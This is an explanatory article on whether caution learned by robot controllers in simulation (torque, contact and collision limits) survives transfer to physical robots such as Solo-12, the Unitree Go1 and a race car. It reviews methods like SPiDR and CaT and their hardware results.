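# Whether caution learned in simulation carries over to physical robots

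## What learned caution is and how its transfer is measured

Sim-to-real transfer is the practice of training a robot's controller in a computer simulation and then running it on a physical machine. Simulation is cheap and fast, and a robot that falls or crashes there damages nothing. Engineers use it to teach jobs such as walking, flying and fitting parts together. Many also use it to teach caution, by recording each simulated collision, excessive force or dangerous speed and training the controller to keep these rare. Whether the robot still avoids harm in a real room, among furniture and people, is a separate question from whether it can still do its job.

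Solo-12, a light four-legged research robot, has motors that should not apply more than 3 newton-metres (Nm) of torque, or turning force. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained it in simulation to follow a commanded speed over stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. They also trained it to keep joint torque, foot impact and many other quantities within limits. They then ran the controllers on the real robot, making ten attempts at each obstacle with each of four training runs. One version climbed the stairs head-on every time, and during those climbs at least one joint exceeded 3 Nm for 0.08% of the time.

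A *policy* is the trained function that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions. *Task skill* is its ability to do the assigned job, such as climbing stairs. *Caution* is behaviour, such as keeping torque low, that the policy learned because training penalised or limited harm, and that the task reward alone would not have produced.

The condition about the task reward matters because a robot can learn to avoid some harm from that reward alone. If a robot earns reward for reaching the far side of a room and a wall blocks its way, training for the task is enough to teach it to go around. Brushing the wall on the way past may not reduce its reward unless training counts contact as harm. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) gives a clear example from simulation, using a legged robot that walks and handles objects. When training enforced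 every limit, the robot spent 6.45% of an episode beyond one of them, compared with 52.91% when training left that limit out, and the difference is learned caution.

### Rewards, costs and limits

In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error. At each time step it receives sensor readings and picks an action, and the simulator returns a number, the reward, which is high when the task goes well. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards over time. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The method needs a huge amount of practice, so simulation suits it. Chane-Sane and colleagues trained their obstacle-climbing policies on 4,096 simulated robots in parallel, which took about ten hours on one graphics processor.

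Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number at each step, the *cost*, which records unsafe behaviour and stays separate from the reward. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, a method for safe transfer, state the problem in its standard form:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where π is the policy, J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] is the expected discounted sum of rewards r over time steps t, and C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] is the same sum for the costs c. The *cost limit* d is the largest expected total cost that the designer allows. A robot can have several limits at once, each with its own cost and its own d.

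The designer's definition of the cost determines what a limit restricts. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) used two kinds of cost to train six four-legged robots and a two-legged one. For events that should almost never happen, such as the trunk touching the ground, the cost is 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise, so the limit caps the event's probability. For quantities that matter on average, such as how fast a foot slides on contact, the cost is the quantity itself. Their algorithm converts a per-step ceiling D into a discounted total d = D/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, a ceiling of 1% of steps becomes a discounted total of 1.

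Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps is weaker than guaranteeing that there are none. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, aim for a high probability that the robot stays inside a safe region at every step of a run, and they get it by making the limit very small. The chance of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so an undiscounted limit of 0.05 means that at least 95% of runs contain none. A limit of 25 gives no such guarantee, because a policy could be unsafe for 25 steps in every run and still comply.

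The simpler alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward and train on r − λc, where the weight λ sets how much a unit of harm counts against a unit of progress. A common way to solve the constrained problem, described by Rabiei and colleagues, uses the same expression, and for any fixed λ the two are the same training problem. An engineer using a penalty picks λ and finds out afterwards how much harm the policy does, whereas an engineer using a limit picks d, and training raises λ while the cost is above d and lowers it while the cost is below. Kim and colleagues argue that d is far easier to choose because it has a physical meaning, and some joint limits come straight from the robot's description file. Penalty weights have no comparable physical meaning, and reward-only controllers for legged robots often need more than ten hand-tuned terms.

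*CaT* instead teaches the simulated robot to respect a limit by scaling down all the reward it could still earn after a breach, in proportion to the size of the breach. Whichever method the engineer uses, it acts only during training. The physical robot runs a fixed policy, and nothing adjusts λ or reduces reward. Unless someone has added a separate safeguard, the limit holds only as far as the learned behaviour respects it.

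### Why the real robot is a different problem

No simulator reproduces the world exactly. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey, describes the differences for each part of the robot. Most simulators let a motor deliver its commanded torque at once, while a real motor lags, has dead zones and weakens as the battery voltage drops. Simulators use point contacts and simplified friction, but real surfaces deform and real friction changes with sliding speed. Many simulators add noise of a fixed size to sensor readings, but a real depth camera is less accurate at a distance and at the edges of objects. On a real robot, messages between components can arrive late or not at all. Textures, lighting and lens effects also look different. According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of training data for robot arms and hands, careful modelling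 can often reduce mismatches in geometry and calibration, but mismatches in friction, contact and motor response are harder to remove.

Differences between simulation and hardware may not affect every kind of caution equally. Staying within a torque limit depends on motors and contact, while keeping half a metre from a person depends on sensing and delay. Scoring can also be harder on hardware. Training may use facts that only the simulator has, such as the exact moment of every collision, and a real robot may have no sensor for them. The cost signal used in training then can't be measured directly on the robot, so researchers need an observer or an outside instrument to count the harm.

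Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the *reality gap*, the difference between simulation and the real world, from the *performance gap*, the difference in how well the same policy performs in each. A policy can tolerate a large reality gap if it is robust to what changed. They define the performance gap using expected reward, but it can be calculated the same way for expected cost. They list success rate, cumulative reward and task-specific figures such as time to the goal as measures of transfer. A robot could do well on all of these while bumping into furniture if its reward did not count the collisions.

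The most common remedy is *domain randomization*, which means training a policy in many simulated versions of the world, with varied physics or images, so that the real world may fall within the range the policy can handle. *SwingBot* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot to swing by its arms, varies the mass of the robot's base by 15% either way and the strength of the arm motors from 60% to 120% of nominal. It also delays actions by up to five time steps and observations by up to three.

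Kim and colleagues call it well known that one controller trained with randomization across a very broad range of robot bodies tends to be conservative. Randomization also doesn't guarantee that the physical robot will stay within a limit. The usual constraint, as As and colleagues write it out, keeps the cost under the limit d *on average* over the randomized worlds, so some worlds can exceed it while others compensate. The physical robot exists in only one world, which may lie outside the randomized range altogether.

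*Zero-shot transfer* means running a simulation-trained policy on hardware with no further training. As and colleagues set a stricter standard for safety: the policy must meet its cost limit on the real system without any earlier contact with it. They tested this in five trials on a remote-controlled car and ten on a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. Such small numbers are one reason many researchers also run a *sim-to-sim test*, in which a different simulator replaces the hardware. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) pairs a deliberately optimistic training simulator with a second "production" environment, also software, and repeats training 20 times from different random seeds. Few laboratories could do that with physical robots. But a sim-to-sim test cannot expose an effect that both simulators leave out, so it is weaker evidence than even a small hardware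 trial of the same policy.

### Ways of counting harm

The *violation rate per time step* is the share of steps in which the robot broke a stated safety limit. The 0.08% for Solo-12 on the stairs is an example. The *violation rate per trial* is the share of trials with at least one violation. A *collision rate* is either the share of trials with unwanted contact or the number of contacts per unit of distance. A *dirty success* is a trial in which the robot reaches its goal but has a collision on the way, and a *timeout* is a trial in which it runs out of time.

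Suppose a wheeled delivery robot makes ten trips of 20 metres across an office, taking ten control steps per second. It incurs a cost of 1 for each step in which it touches anything, and the limit is an average cost of 5 per trip. On nine trips it reaches the goal in 50 seconds, but on four of those it rubs against a chair for half a second. On the tenth, it stops in front of an open doorway and stays there until the 100-second time limit.

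| Measure (invented figures) | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Success rate | 9 of 10 trips |
| Violation rate per time step | 20 of 5,500 steps, or 0.36% |
| Average cost per trip, limit 5 | 2 |
| Violation rate per trial | 4 of 10 trips |
| Collisions per distance | 4 in 180 metres |
| Dirty successes | 4 of 9 successes |
| Timeouts | 1 of 10 trips |

The robot stayed well below its cost limit and touched nothing for more than 99% of the time, but it hit a chair on four of its ten trips. On one of the six trips without a collision, it did nothing useful.

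Real evaluations diverge in the same way. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) ran six published navigation agents, which follow spoken-style directions through simulated buildings, and logged every contact. One of them, ETP-R1, was in contact for 4.0% of the steps in an average run, but 41.7% of its successful runs included some contact. Under a cruder rule, which registers a collision only if the agent fails to move, that share fell to 6.4%. By default, the simulator lets an agent slide along a wall after hitting it. With sliding switched off, success rates for the six agents fell by between 11.7 and 36.1 percentage points, because contact now stopped them.

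Different hardware tests can also use the same word for different events. *Narrate2Nav* (2025), which tests a robot moving among people, counts a collision whenever a person has to give way to the robot, even if they don't touch. *Embodied-Navigator* (2026) counts a physical trial as failed if the robot exceeds a time limit or if the safety operator takes over to prevent a crash. That rule is sensible for measuring success, but readers can't tell from the failure rate alone whether a robot ran out of time or nearly crashed.

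*Over-conservatism* is avoiding safe actions in a way that hurts task performance. *Freezing* is its extreme form, in which the robot stops or refuses to act although a safe way forward exists. Both can make a robot's safety score misleadingly high. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose robot-arm models on simulated household tasks. Before fine-tuning on those tasks, the models looked safe in 78–83% of runs, but 30–54% of the runs in which they engaged with the task contained a violation. Zero violations can also be the wrong target. In the lunar study, a policy that never broke one particular soft limit could not have reached the most distant commanded positions in the time allowed.

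### Four possible results

A policy moved to hardware can keep both its caution and its skill, as Solo-12's did on the head-on stairs. It can also keep its skill but lose its caution, so that the robot does its job but breaks its limit, as As and colleagues saw on the Go1 with ordinary domain randomization. A third possibility is that the policy keeps its caution while losing some skill. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports 500 real trials of a wheeled Clearpath Jackal in a laboratory laid out like its simulation. Success fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0%, while the safety rate barely changed, from 99.1% to 99.2%. Finally, the policy can lose both, so that the robot fails at its task and does harm.

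Sorting a real experiment into one of these depends on what "survive" means. A policy can double its violation rate on hardware and still be inside its limit. Another can break a limit on hardware that it was already breaking in simulation, in which case no caution was lost in transfer. The hardware result should be compared with both the limit and the simulated result, but many experiments report only one comparison. A low violation rate can also result from the robot doing less of the task. On stairs taken sideways, the same version of the Solo-12 policy succeeded in 42.5% of attempts, with some joint over the torque limit for 0.3% of the time. Chane-Sane and colleagues write that it "often refuses" those stairs. A version that treated the task itself as a constraint succeeded in 85.0% of attempts and was over the limit for 1.8% of the time. Without a matching policy that never had the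 limit, it is hard to tell whether the lower violation rate reflects better caution or less climbing.

The first hardware case is a cost limit that held in simulation but was exceeded on real machines. The rest are grouped by type of robot: walking robots, wheeled robots, drones, arms and household machines. A comparison across all of them comes last.

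## A cost limit met in simulation and broken on hardware

As and colleagues trained two sets of policies for the same robots, tasks and cost limits, one with ordinary domain randomization and the other with SPiDR, which adds one term to the simulated cost and leaves the rest of the training unchanged. The ordinary policies met their limit in simulation but exceeded it on a real remote-controlled race car and a real Unitree Go1. The SPiDR policies stayed within the limit on both machines.

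### What counted as harm on each robot

The car had to drive to a fixed goal inside a rectangular arena without hitting three obstacles made of tyres. At each time step its cost was

cost = kinetic energy (if the car is within an obstacle's radius) + 1 (if the car is outside the arena)

Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so hitting a tyre twice as fast quadruples the cost. A motion-capture system, with cameras placed around the room, measured the car's position and heading, and a filter estimated its speed. The obstacles did not move, so the researchers could calculate the cost from these measurements without contact sensors.

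The Go1 had to walk on flat ground while following commands to move forwards at up to 0.45 metres per second, move sideways and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 at every step in which any joint was past 75% of its maximum angle in either direction, and 0 otherwise. As and colleagues were worried about the legs hitting each other, which can happen before any joint reaches its limit and can make the robot fall or damage it. They based the cost on joint angles because the robot measures these accurately without estimation. The cost therefore measures the danger only indirectly, and a robot could exceed the cost limit without its legs touching.

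On both robots, then, the researchers could measure the same quantity that training had penalised.

### Results on the real machines

As and colleagues trained each method from five random seeds and gave every policy the same sequence of commands in its ten trials on the Go1. They write that domain randomization "dramatically violates" the cost limit on both robots.

On the Go1, both methods earned less reward on the real robot than in simulation, by about the same amount, so the violation did not come with an extra loss of walking ability. The SPiDR robot completed all its trials without falling. On the car, the more cautious SPiDR policy was also better at the task. It drove more slowly and stopped at the goal, while the ordinary policy often drove too fast and overshot. Caution and skill don't always trade off, and on a fast car with little grip they may require the same behaviour.

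The same result appeared with a second training algorithm, which makes it less likely to be a quirk of the first. The main experiments used SAC, which learns repeatedly from stored experience. As and colleagues repeated the Go1 experiment with PPO, which learns from fresh experience in small steps and is a standard choice for legged robots. Domain randomization again met the limit in simulation and broke it on the robot, and SPiDR again kept to it.

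They also tried two other ways of making a policy careful. One of them, RAMU, a method by Queeney and Benosman, trains in a single simulator but gives bad outcomes extra weight when estimating future reward and cost. On the real Go1 it followed the commands in 12% of trials, plus or minus 4.8 percentage points, and fell in the rest. (Ten trials cannot produce 12%, so the figure must pool several policies.) This is a poor test of risk aversion, which As and colleagues more or less acknowledge. They suspect that RAMU failed because it never trained on varied physics, and they note that it could be combined with domain randomization, which they did not try. In simulated tests on standard benchmark tasks, where the physics changed less, RAMU did about as well as SPiDR.

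A simpler alternative is to train with a stricter limit and hope that the margin covers the amount by which real cost exceeds simulated cost. As and colleagues tried this for the car with simulated limits of 7.5 and 0. The real cost fell but stayed above the true limit. With the limit at 0, the training algorithm could not find a policy that complied even in simulation, so that result reflects the difficulty of training with no allowance as well as the difficulty of transfer.

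### Why the average over simulators comes out too low

Suppose an engineer trains a policy in three simulators and limits the average across them to 10 unsafe steps per run. Here are two ways the real robot can break that limit even though the policy met it in training.

| Invented figures, limit 10 | Simulator A | Simulator B | Simulator C | Average | Real robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
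| Floor friction varies, and the real floor is like C | 2 | 6 | 19 | 9 | 19 |
| Simulators agree, and all omit motor lag | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 16 |

The training data contained the information about the slippery floor, but averaging hid it. No amount of attention to the simulated results would have helped with the motor lag, because every simulator was wrong in the same direction.

Training makes both problems worse. A policy can usually earn more reward by taking a little more risk, so training raises the simulated cost until it is close to the limit. The finished policy then has almost no margin, and even a small error that underestimates the cost puts it over. The policy may also learn to favour situations where the simulator underestimates the cost, because it can earn reward there without adding much to the simulated total.

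As and colleagues prove that a limit can fail in this way however close the simulators are to reality. Their proof uses a small invented problem, illustrated here with example numbers. A robot chooses once between two routes. Each route leads either to a busy corridor, where the robot earns 1 unit of reward and incurs 1 unit of cost at every later step, or to an empty room, where it earns and incurs nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted cost of reaching the corridor is 9. In every simulator, route A leads to the corridor 60% of the time and route B 50% of the time. In reality the figures are 70% and 60%. The limit on expected discounted cost is 5.4.

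In simulation, route A has an expected cost of 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, which just meets the limit, and it earns more reward than route B, so the policy learns to take it. In reality, route A's expected cost is 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, which exceeds the limit. Route B's would have been 5.4, within the limit. All the simulators in this example are identical, so weighting them differently in training would make no difference.

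Training on a wider range of simulations may not help either. In a software version of the car task, As and colleagues randomized the throttle setting between 0.4 and 0.6, then widened the range in stages to 0.1–0.9. The policy still broke its limit in the test simulator, which modelled the forces between tyre and ground and the detailed behaviour of the motor. The training simulators left these out, so varying the throttle changed the simulated car's speed but could not make it skid.

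### Using disagreement between simulators as a warning

SPiDR starts from an upper bound on what a policy will cost on the real robot. Let m(s, a) be the distance between what a simulator predicts will happen next, when the robot takes action a in state s, and what really would happen. The state is the full description of the robot at that moment, such as its position and speed. As and colleagues show that

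real cost ≤ average simulated cost + average of [ γL / (1 − γ) × m(s, a) ]

where the last average runs over the simulators and over the situations that the policy reaches in them. L measures how sharply the expected future cost can change when the state changes a little. The factor γ/(1 − γ) is there because an error made now affects everything that comes later. With γ at 0.99 it equals 99, so small errors matter a great deal. If a policy has a simulated cost of 9, L is 2 and the average mismatch is 0.01, the second term is 99 × 2 × 0.01 = 1.98. The real cost could be anything up to about 11, and a limit of 10 is no longer safe.

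If training kept the whole right-hand side under the limit, the real cost would have to be under it too. But m compares the simulator with the real robot, so nobody can calculate it without real data. As and colleagues replace it with something they can calculate, which is how much the randomized simulators disagree with each other. Training then works like this:

1. The algorithm draws a set of randomized simulators and runs the current policy in all of them, as in ordinary domain randomization.
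2. At every step, it also gives the same state and action to a group of n other randomized simulators, and each predicts the next state.
3. It calculates the variance of each part of the predicted state across the group and adds these variances up. Call the total v.
4. It replaces the cost c with c + κv, where κ is a weight chosen by the engineer (λ in their notation, though it has nothing to do with the λ that prices cost against reward).
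5. Any standard algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning then trains the policy on the new cost, with the original limit.

Suppose four simulators predict the car's speed after a hard press of the throttle as 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3 metres per second, and agree about everything else. The variance is 0.0125. With a weight of 45, one of those As and colleagues used on the real car, the extra cost for that step would be about 0.56. If a gentle press gives predictions of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, the extra cost is under 0.01. The policy thus learns that hard acceleration adds cost even when there is no tyre nearby, which fits the slower driving they saw on the real car.

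In a simpler task, swinging up a pole hinged to a moving cart, the disagreement between simulators generally grew with the force of the action. Whenever the cart was pushing at all, the disagreement peaked when the pole was near upright, where a tiny difference in physics determines which way the pole falls. A penalty that varies with disagreement therefore has an advantage over lowering the cost limit, which amounts to adding the same penalty everywhere. A uniform margin large enough for the risky moments would also restrict the robot when the simulators are reliable.

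In the software tests, groups of eight or more simulators kept the cost within its limit, and training with up to 32 took only slightly longer than ordinary domain randomization.

### What the guarantee needs

As and colleagues prove that a policy that meets the limit with the penalty added will also meet it on the real robot, provided the penalty is at least as large as the true mismatch term. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption, so the guarantee depends on whether variance between simulators reliably covers the mismatch. In their slides for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, they call disagreement between simulators "a good heuristic", which seems a fair description.

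They do give conditions under which it is more than that. In simplified form, their result is that with high probability

m(s, a) ≤ C₁v(s, a) + C₂ε + terms that shrink as n grows

where C₁ and C₂ are constants and ε measures how far the real robot is from the simulators taken together. The ε term does not depend on v. It is still there when the simulators agree perfectly, and more simulators won't reduce it. This is the motor-lag case from the table above. If every simulated motor responds instantly and the real one is late, the simulators can agree closely about where a leg will be at the next step and all be wrong. Their disagreement then reflects the variation that the engineer put in, and lag was never part of it.

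SPiDR adds only κv to the cost, so κv has to be large enough to cover the ε term as well. That is possible only if v never falls to zero, so As and colleagues assume a minimum spread in the predicted next states. They argue that this assumption is mild because real systems are noisy. But the spread has to be present in the simulators, and even then κ must be large enough for an ε that nobody can measure without running the robot. The assumption about ε also fails if the real robot can do something that is impossible in all the simulators, such as skidding when none of them models tyre slip, because their measure of distance then becomes infinite.

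Two other assumptions fit real robots loosely. The first is that a change in the robot's state changes the expected future cost by at most L times as much. But the costs in both experiments jump at a threshold. On the Go1 the cost goes from 0 to 1 as a joint passes 75% of its range, so the expected total jumps there too and, strictly speaking, no finite L exists. The second assumption is that the number of possible states is finite. The constants in the second result depend on that number, but a robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously. SPiDR can still work on a robot that doesn't meet these assumptions, so its success on the car and the Go1 is evidence that it is a well-chosen heuristic, but only weak evidence that the theorem applies to those machines.

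As and colleagues also checked the heuristic in six software tasks where, unlike on hardware, they could compare the penalty with the actual gap between training cost and test cost. The penalty was larger than the gap in all six, though barely so for a walking humanoid. One of the six was the car task with the missing tyre forces, where SPiDR was the only method that met the limit. None of the training simulators modelled tyre slip, so their predictions could not have differed on it. Their predictions probably differed most under hard acceleration, which is also when real tyres slip, so a penalty for one kind of uncertainty happened to guard against another. This may often happen, because fast, forceful motion is hard to simulate for many reasons at once. The penalty would be less likely to guard against an error that shows up in slow, gentle motion, where the simulators' predictions all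 agree.

The choice of the penalty weight κ complicates the claim of zero-shot safety. For their hardware experiments, As and colleagues estimated the typical size of v in simulation and picked a range of weights that made the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. They started with the largest weight on the real robot and lowered it until the measured cost was close to the limit. On the car they tested weights of 45, 55, 60 and 65, and reported that 45 kept within the limit and performed well. They argue that the first run is safe if the starting weight is large enough, and that later runs only improve performance. That is reasonable, but deciding what is large enough depends on the engineer's judgement of the simulator. They also chose the best-performing policy using real measurements, which ordinary domain randomization could not use in the same way because it has no weight to adjust.

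### Tests and alternatives in 2026

SPiDR had a less perfect record in an independent comparison. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, trained several methods in 2,048 simulated environments and tested them in 64 new ones, some of them well outside the training range. Their "deployment" results come from these new simulations and involve no physical robot. The tasks were PointGoal2, in which a simulated robot moves to a target while avoiding hazards, and autonomous driving.

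| Average cost | PointGoal2, training | PointGoal2, new environments | Driving, training | Driving, new environments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Domain randomization | 9.63 | 35.92 ± 5.45 | 15.38 | 21.58 ± 4.47 |
| SPiDR | 9.95 | 11.20 ± 1.65 | 15.55 | 18.53 ± 4.15 |
| Han and Feng's method | 9.46 | 8.86 ± 0.85 | 14.00 | 16.80 ± 3.33 |

The PointGoal2 policies all finished training with costs just under the limit. In the new environments, domain randomization produced more than three times the permitted cost, which was worse than the 29.62 reached by a policy trained in a single standard simulator. SPiDR removed most of the excess but still ended over the limit, though by less than the stated uncertainty. As and colleagues had reported that SPiDR met the limit on PointGoal2. The two tests used different learning algorithms and test environments, and the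 result also depends on κ, so neither group necessarily made a mistake. But the disagreement suggests that SPiDR doesn't automatically leave enough margin to stay under the limit.

SPiDR also earned much less reward than domain randomization in the new PointGoal2 environments, 43.44 compared with 83.17. Han and Feng observed that a SPiDR agent may stop moving altogether to avoid cost. This freezing did not occur in the Go1 trials. Their own method did a little better on both cost and reward, but unlike SPiDR, it has the advantage of continuing to collect data after deployment. It uses the data to estimate what kind of environment it is in and becomes less cautious as the estimate improves.

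Others use SPiDR as a starting point for learning on the real system. The method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) needs an initial policy that is already safe, and in its software experiments SPiDR provides that policy. The robot can then improve with data from the system it will work on. Only such data can reveal an error shared by every simulator. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* also relies on data from the target system. It evaluates each proposed policy using runs of the policy already in service, so an untested policy doesn't have to run to be judged. Both approaches need an acceptably safe first policy, so neither removes the need for something like SPiDR.

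All of these limits concern expected total cost. Rabiei and colleagues argue that cumulative limits like this degrade gracefully when the real system differs from the simulated one, but that a requirement to be safe at every single step may not. They study policies trained on a simplified model, such as a drone that tilts instantly to whatever angle the policy commands. On the full system a separate controller has to produce that tilt, and it lags behind. If the policy is safe throughout a run with probability at least 1 − δ in the simple model, they show that on the full system

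probability of staying safe throughout ≥ 1 − δ − K(e₀ + βV)/(1 − α)

Here e₀ is the controller's initial error, α is the share of that error left after each step, β is how much new error a change of command creates, V is the total change in commands over the run, and K is the sensitivity of the drone's motion to the error. With invented values of δ = 0.05, K = 0.1, e₀ = 0.1, α = 0.8, β = 0.2 and V = 1, a policy that is safe in 95% of simulated runs is guaranteed to be safe in only 80% of full-system runs. Doubling the total change in commands to V = 2 lowers the guarantee to 70%. Unlike the mismatch in SPiDR's bound, the controller's error can be measured on the machine and reduced with a better controller.

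## Torque and contact limits in walking robots

Walking can damage a legged robot by overheating its motors, driving its feet into the ground too hard, or knocking a knee against the edge of a step. Solo-12 is a demanding test of caution because it is weak and easy to break. *SoloParkour* (Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues, 2024) describes the robot's 3D-printed plastic shells and exposed electronics, and notes that a Go1 has two to three times the thrust-to-weight ratio of Solo-12. The stairs, slope and platform of the obstacle course described earlier therefore pushed Solo-12's motors close to their safe limits.

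### How breaking a limit costs future reward

CaT stands for "constraints as terminations". Engineers who train walking robots often end a simulated episode when the robot's body hits the ground, so that it loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards. Chane-Sane and colleagues apply the same idea to every limit, but usually make the loss partial. At each time step they calculate a termination probability δ:

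δ = the largest value, over all limits i, of pᵢ × min(xᵢ / mᵢ, 1)

Here xᵢ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i at that step, or zero if it is within the limit, and mᵢ is a moving average of the worst excess in recent training data. The engineer chooses pᵢ, the highest termination probability that limit i can cause. The algorithm multiplies the reward at that step, and all later reward, by 1 − δ. This is the reward the robot would receive on average if the episode ended with probability δ, but the simulation continues, so the robot can also practise recovering.

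Suppose a knee motor applies 3.3 Nm, 0.3 Nm over the limit. Early in training, the worst recent excess might be 6 Nm and p is 0.05, so δ = 0.05 × 0.3/6 = 0.0025. Late in training, the worst recent excess might be 0.6 Nm and p has risen to 0.25, so the same breach gives δ = 0.25 × 0.3/0.6 = 0.125. If the breach lasts for ten steps, or a fifth of a second, the reward that follows counts for about 98% of its normal value early in training and about 26% late in training.

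The method relies on the reward never being negative, because otherwise the robot might gain by breaking a limit to avoid future negative rewards. It also relies on increasing p gradually. Chane-Sane and colleagues tried ending all future reward at any breach, and separately tried setting p to 1 for every limit. Both versions earned no reward, even on flat ground in simulation. They suggest the likely reason is that an untrained robot is always breaking some limit and so never receives a reward to learn from.

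They kept p at 1 only for the breaches they considered most serious.

| Limit | Value | Highest termination probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knee or body contact | none allowed | 1 |
| Force on each foot | 50 newtons | 1 |
| Joint torque | 3 Nm | 0.05, rising to 0.25 |
| Joint speed | 16 radians per second | 0.05, rising to 0.25 |
| Joint acceleration | 800 radians per second squared | 0.05, rising to 0.25 |
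| Change in commanded joint angle | 80 radians per second | 0.05, rising to 0.25 |

On flat ground they added limits on walking style, such as keeping the body within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of horizontal. The total was more than 60 terms, counting each joint and foot separately.

CaT has no cost limit d. The engineer sets how severely training treats a breach, but not how many breaches are acceptable. A hardware result for Solo-12 therefore can't be within or over a cost limit the way As and colleagues' Go1 results were.

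### Solo-12 on the real course

Chane-Sane and colleagues ran three variants of the policy on the real robot. The reward-tracking variant earned reward for following the commanded speed. The constraint-tracking variant counted a speed error above 0.2 metres per second as another constraint breach. The third variant kept the style limits active on every surface. Each pair of figures below covers 40 attempts at one obstacle, ten for each of four training seeds. The first number is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the second is the share of time with at least one joint above 3 Nm.

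| Obstacle | Reward-tracking | Constraint-tracking | Style limits everywhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stairs, head-on | 100% / 0.08% | 97.5% / 0.5% | 50% / 2.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% / 0.3% | 85% / 1.8% | 40% / 4.8% |
| Slope | 97.5% / 0.3% | 95% / 1.2% | 30% / 2.0% |
| Platform | 77.5% / 1.1% | 85% / 3.4% | 17.5% / 5.4% |
| Average | 79.4% / 0.5% | 90.6% / 1.7% | 34.4% / 3.7% |

On average, the constraint-tracking variant succeeded 11 percentage points more often than the reward-tracking variant but spent more than three times as much time over the torque limit. Part of the difference in time over the limit could come from the reward-tracking variant's refusals on the sideways stairs. But on the head-on stairs and the slope, both variants succeeded at least 95% of the time, and the reward-tracking variant still spent about a sixth as much time over the limit on the stairs and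 a quarter as much on the slope.

Chane-Sane and colleagues suspect that the constraint-tracking variant explores unsafe behaviour more readily in order to keep up with the commanded speed. The formula suggests how this could happen. δ is the largest single value, not a sum, so if a robot is already well behind its commanded speed, exceeding its torque limit doesn't increase δ as long as the torque breach alone would give a smaller value. A large torque breach can mask a smaller speed breach in the same way. In the reward-tracking variant, falling behind isn't a breach, so it can't mask a torque breach.

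The same reasoning may explain the poor results when style limits applied everywhere. To climb the platform, Solo-12 has to tilt its body and lift its shoulders, which breaks the rule about staying horizontal. Applying style limits everywhere also made the robot worse at keeping the torque limit. This variant had the same 3 Nm limit as the others but exceeded it most often on every obstacle, probably in part because struggling with an obstacle takes extra effort.

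### What the course leaves open

Chane-Sane and colleagues give a hardware violation rate only for torque, one of the limits they enforced less strictly in training. They give no hardware figures for foot force or for contact with the knees and body, which they classed as breaches that should never happen. The torque rate is the share of time spent over the limit, so it doesn't measure how far over the robot went. In a ten-second climb, 0.08% of the time is 8 milliseconds, but the torque during those milliseconds could have been 3.1 Nm or 5 Nm.

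There is no simulated violation rate for the same course, so we don't know whether the torque limit held better or worse after transfer. The simulated comparison used flat ground and policies that received no map of the terrain. In that comparison, CaT exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for N-P3O, a method that adds a penalty to the training objective whenever a cost is above its limit. CaT's rate on the real obstacles was also 0.5%, but this match is a coincidence because the policies and tasks were different.

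Neither N-P3O nor any policy without a torque limit was run on the real course, so the 0.5% doesn't show how much caution the policy learned from the limit.

Solo-12 also had unusually good information about the obstacles. External motion-capture cameras tracked its position, and the researchers took the heights of the surrounding ground from the known layout of the course. A robot outside the laboratory has to detect steps with its own camera, which shakes, lags and cannot see behind objects.

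*SoloParkour* addresses this by giving Solo-12 a depth camera. A first policy learns with a map of the nearby terrain, and a second learns from camera images, using both its own experience and recordings of the first policy. Both are trained under CaT, with limits on torque, joint motion and unwanted contact. Camera policies are usually trained to imitate a map policy, but a robot with a perfect map never needs to be careful about what it can't see, whereas a robot with a camera might do best to gather more information before crossing. Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues argue that training the second policy on its own reward and limits allows this behaviour to emerge. The real robot climbed obstacles 1.5 times its own height, and they write that using limits in place of penalties was crucial for transferring these skills safely to the hardware.

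### Real-world logs from a larger robot

Kim and colleagues report a measured hardware cost next to a stated limit, which the Solo-12 course does not. They ran their controllers on two of their seven robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah. On outdoor routes that included a hiking trail, they recorded about 25 minutes of sensor data from Raibo. The robot can measure its own joint angles, speeds and torques, so they could calculate those three costs exactly as in training.

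| Raibo | Limit | Simulation | Outdoors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint angle | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Joint speed | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Joint torque | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

All three costs stayed well within the limit. The torque cost doubled on hardware, but from a very low value in simulation. The trail differs from the simulated terrain, so these changes can't be attributed to transfer alone.

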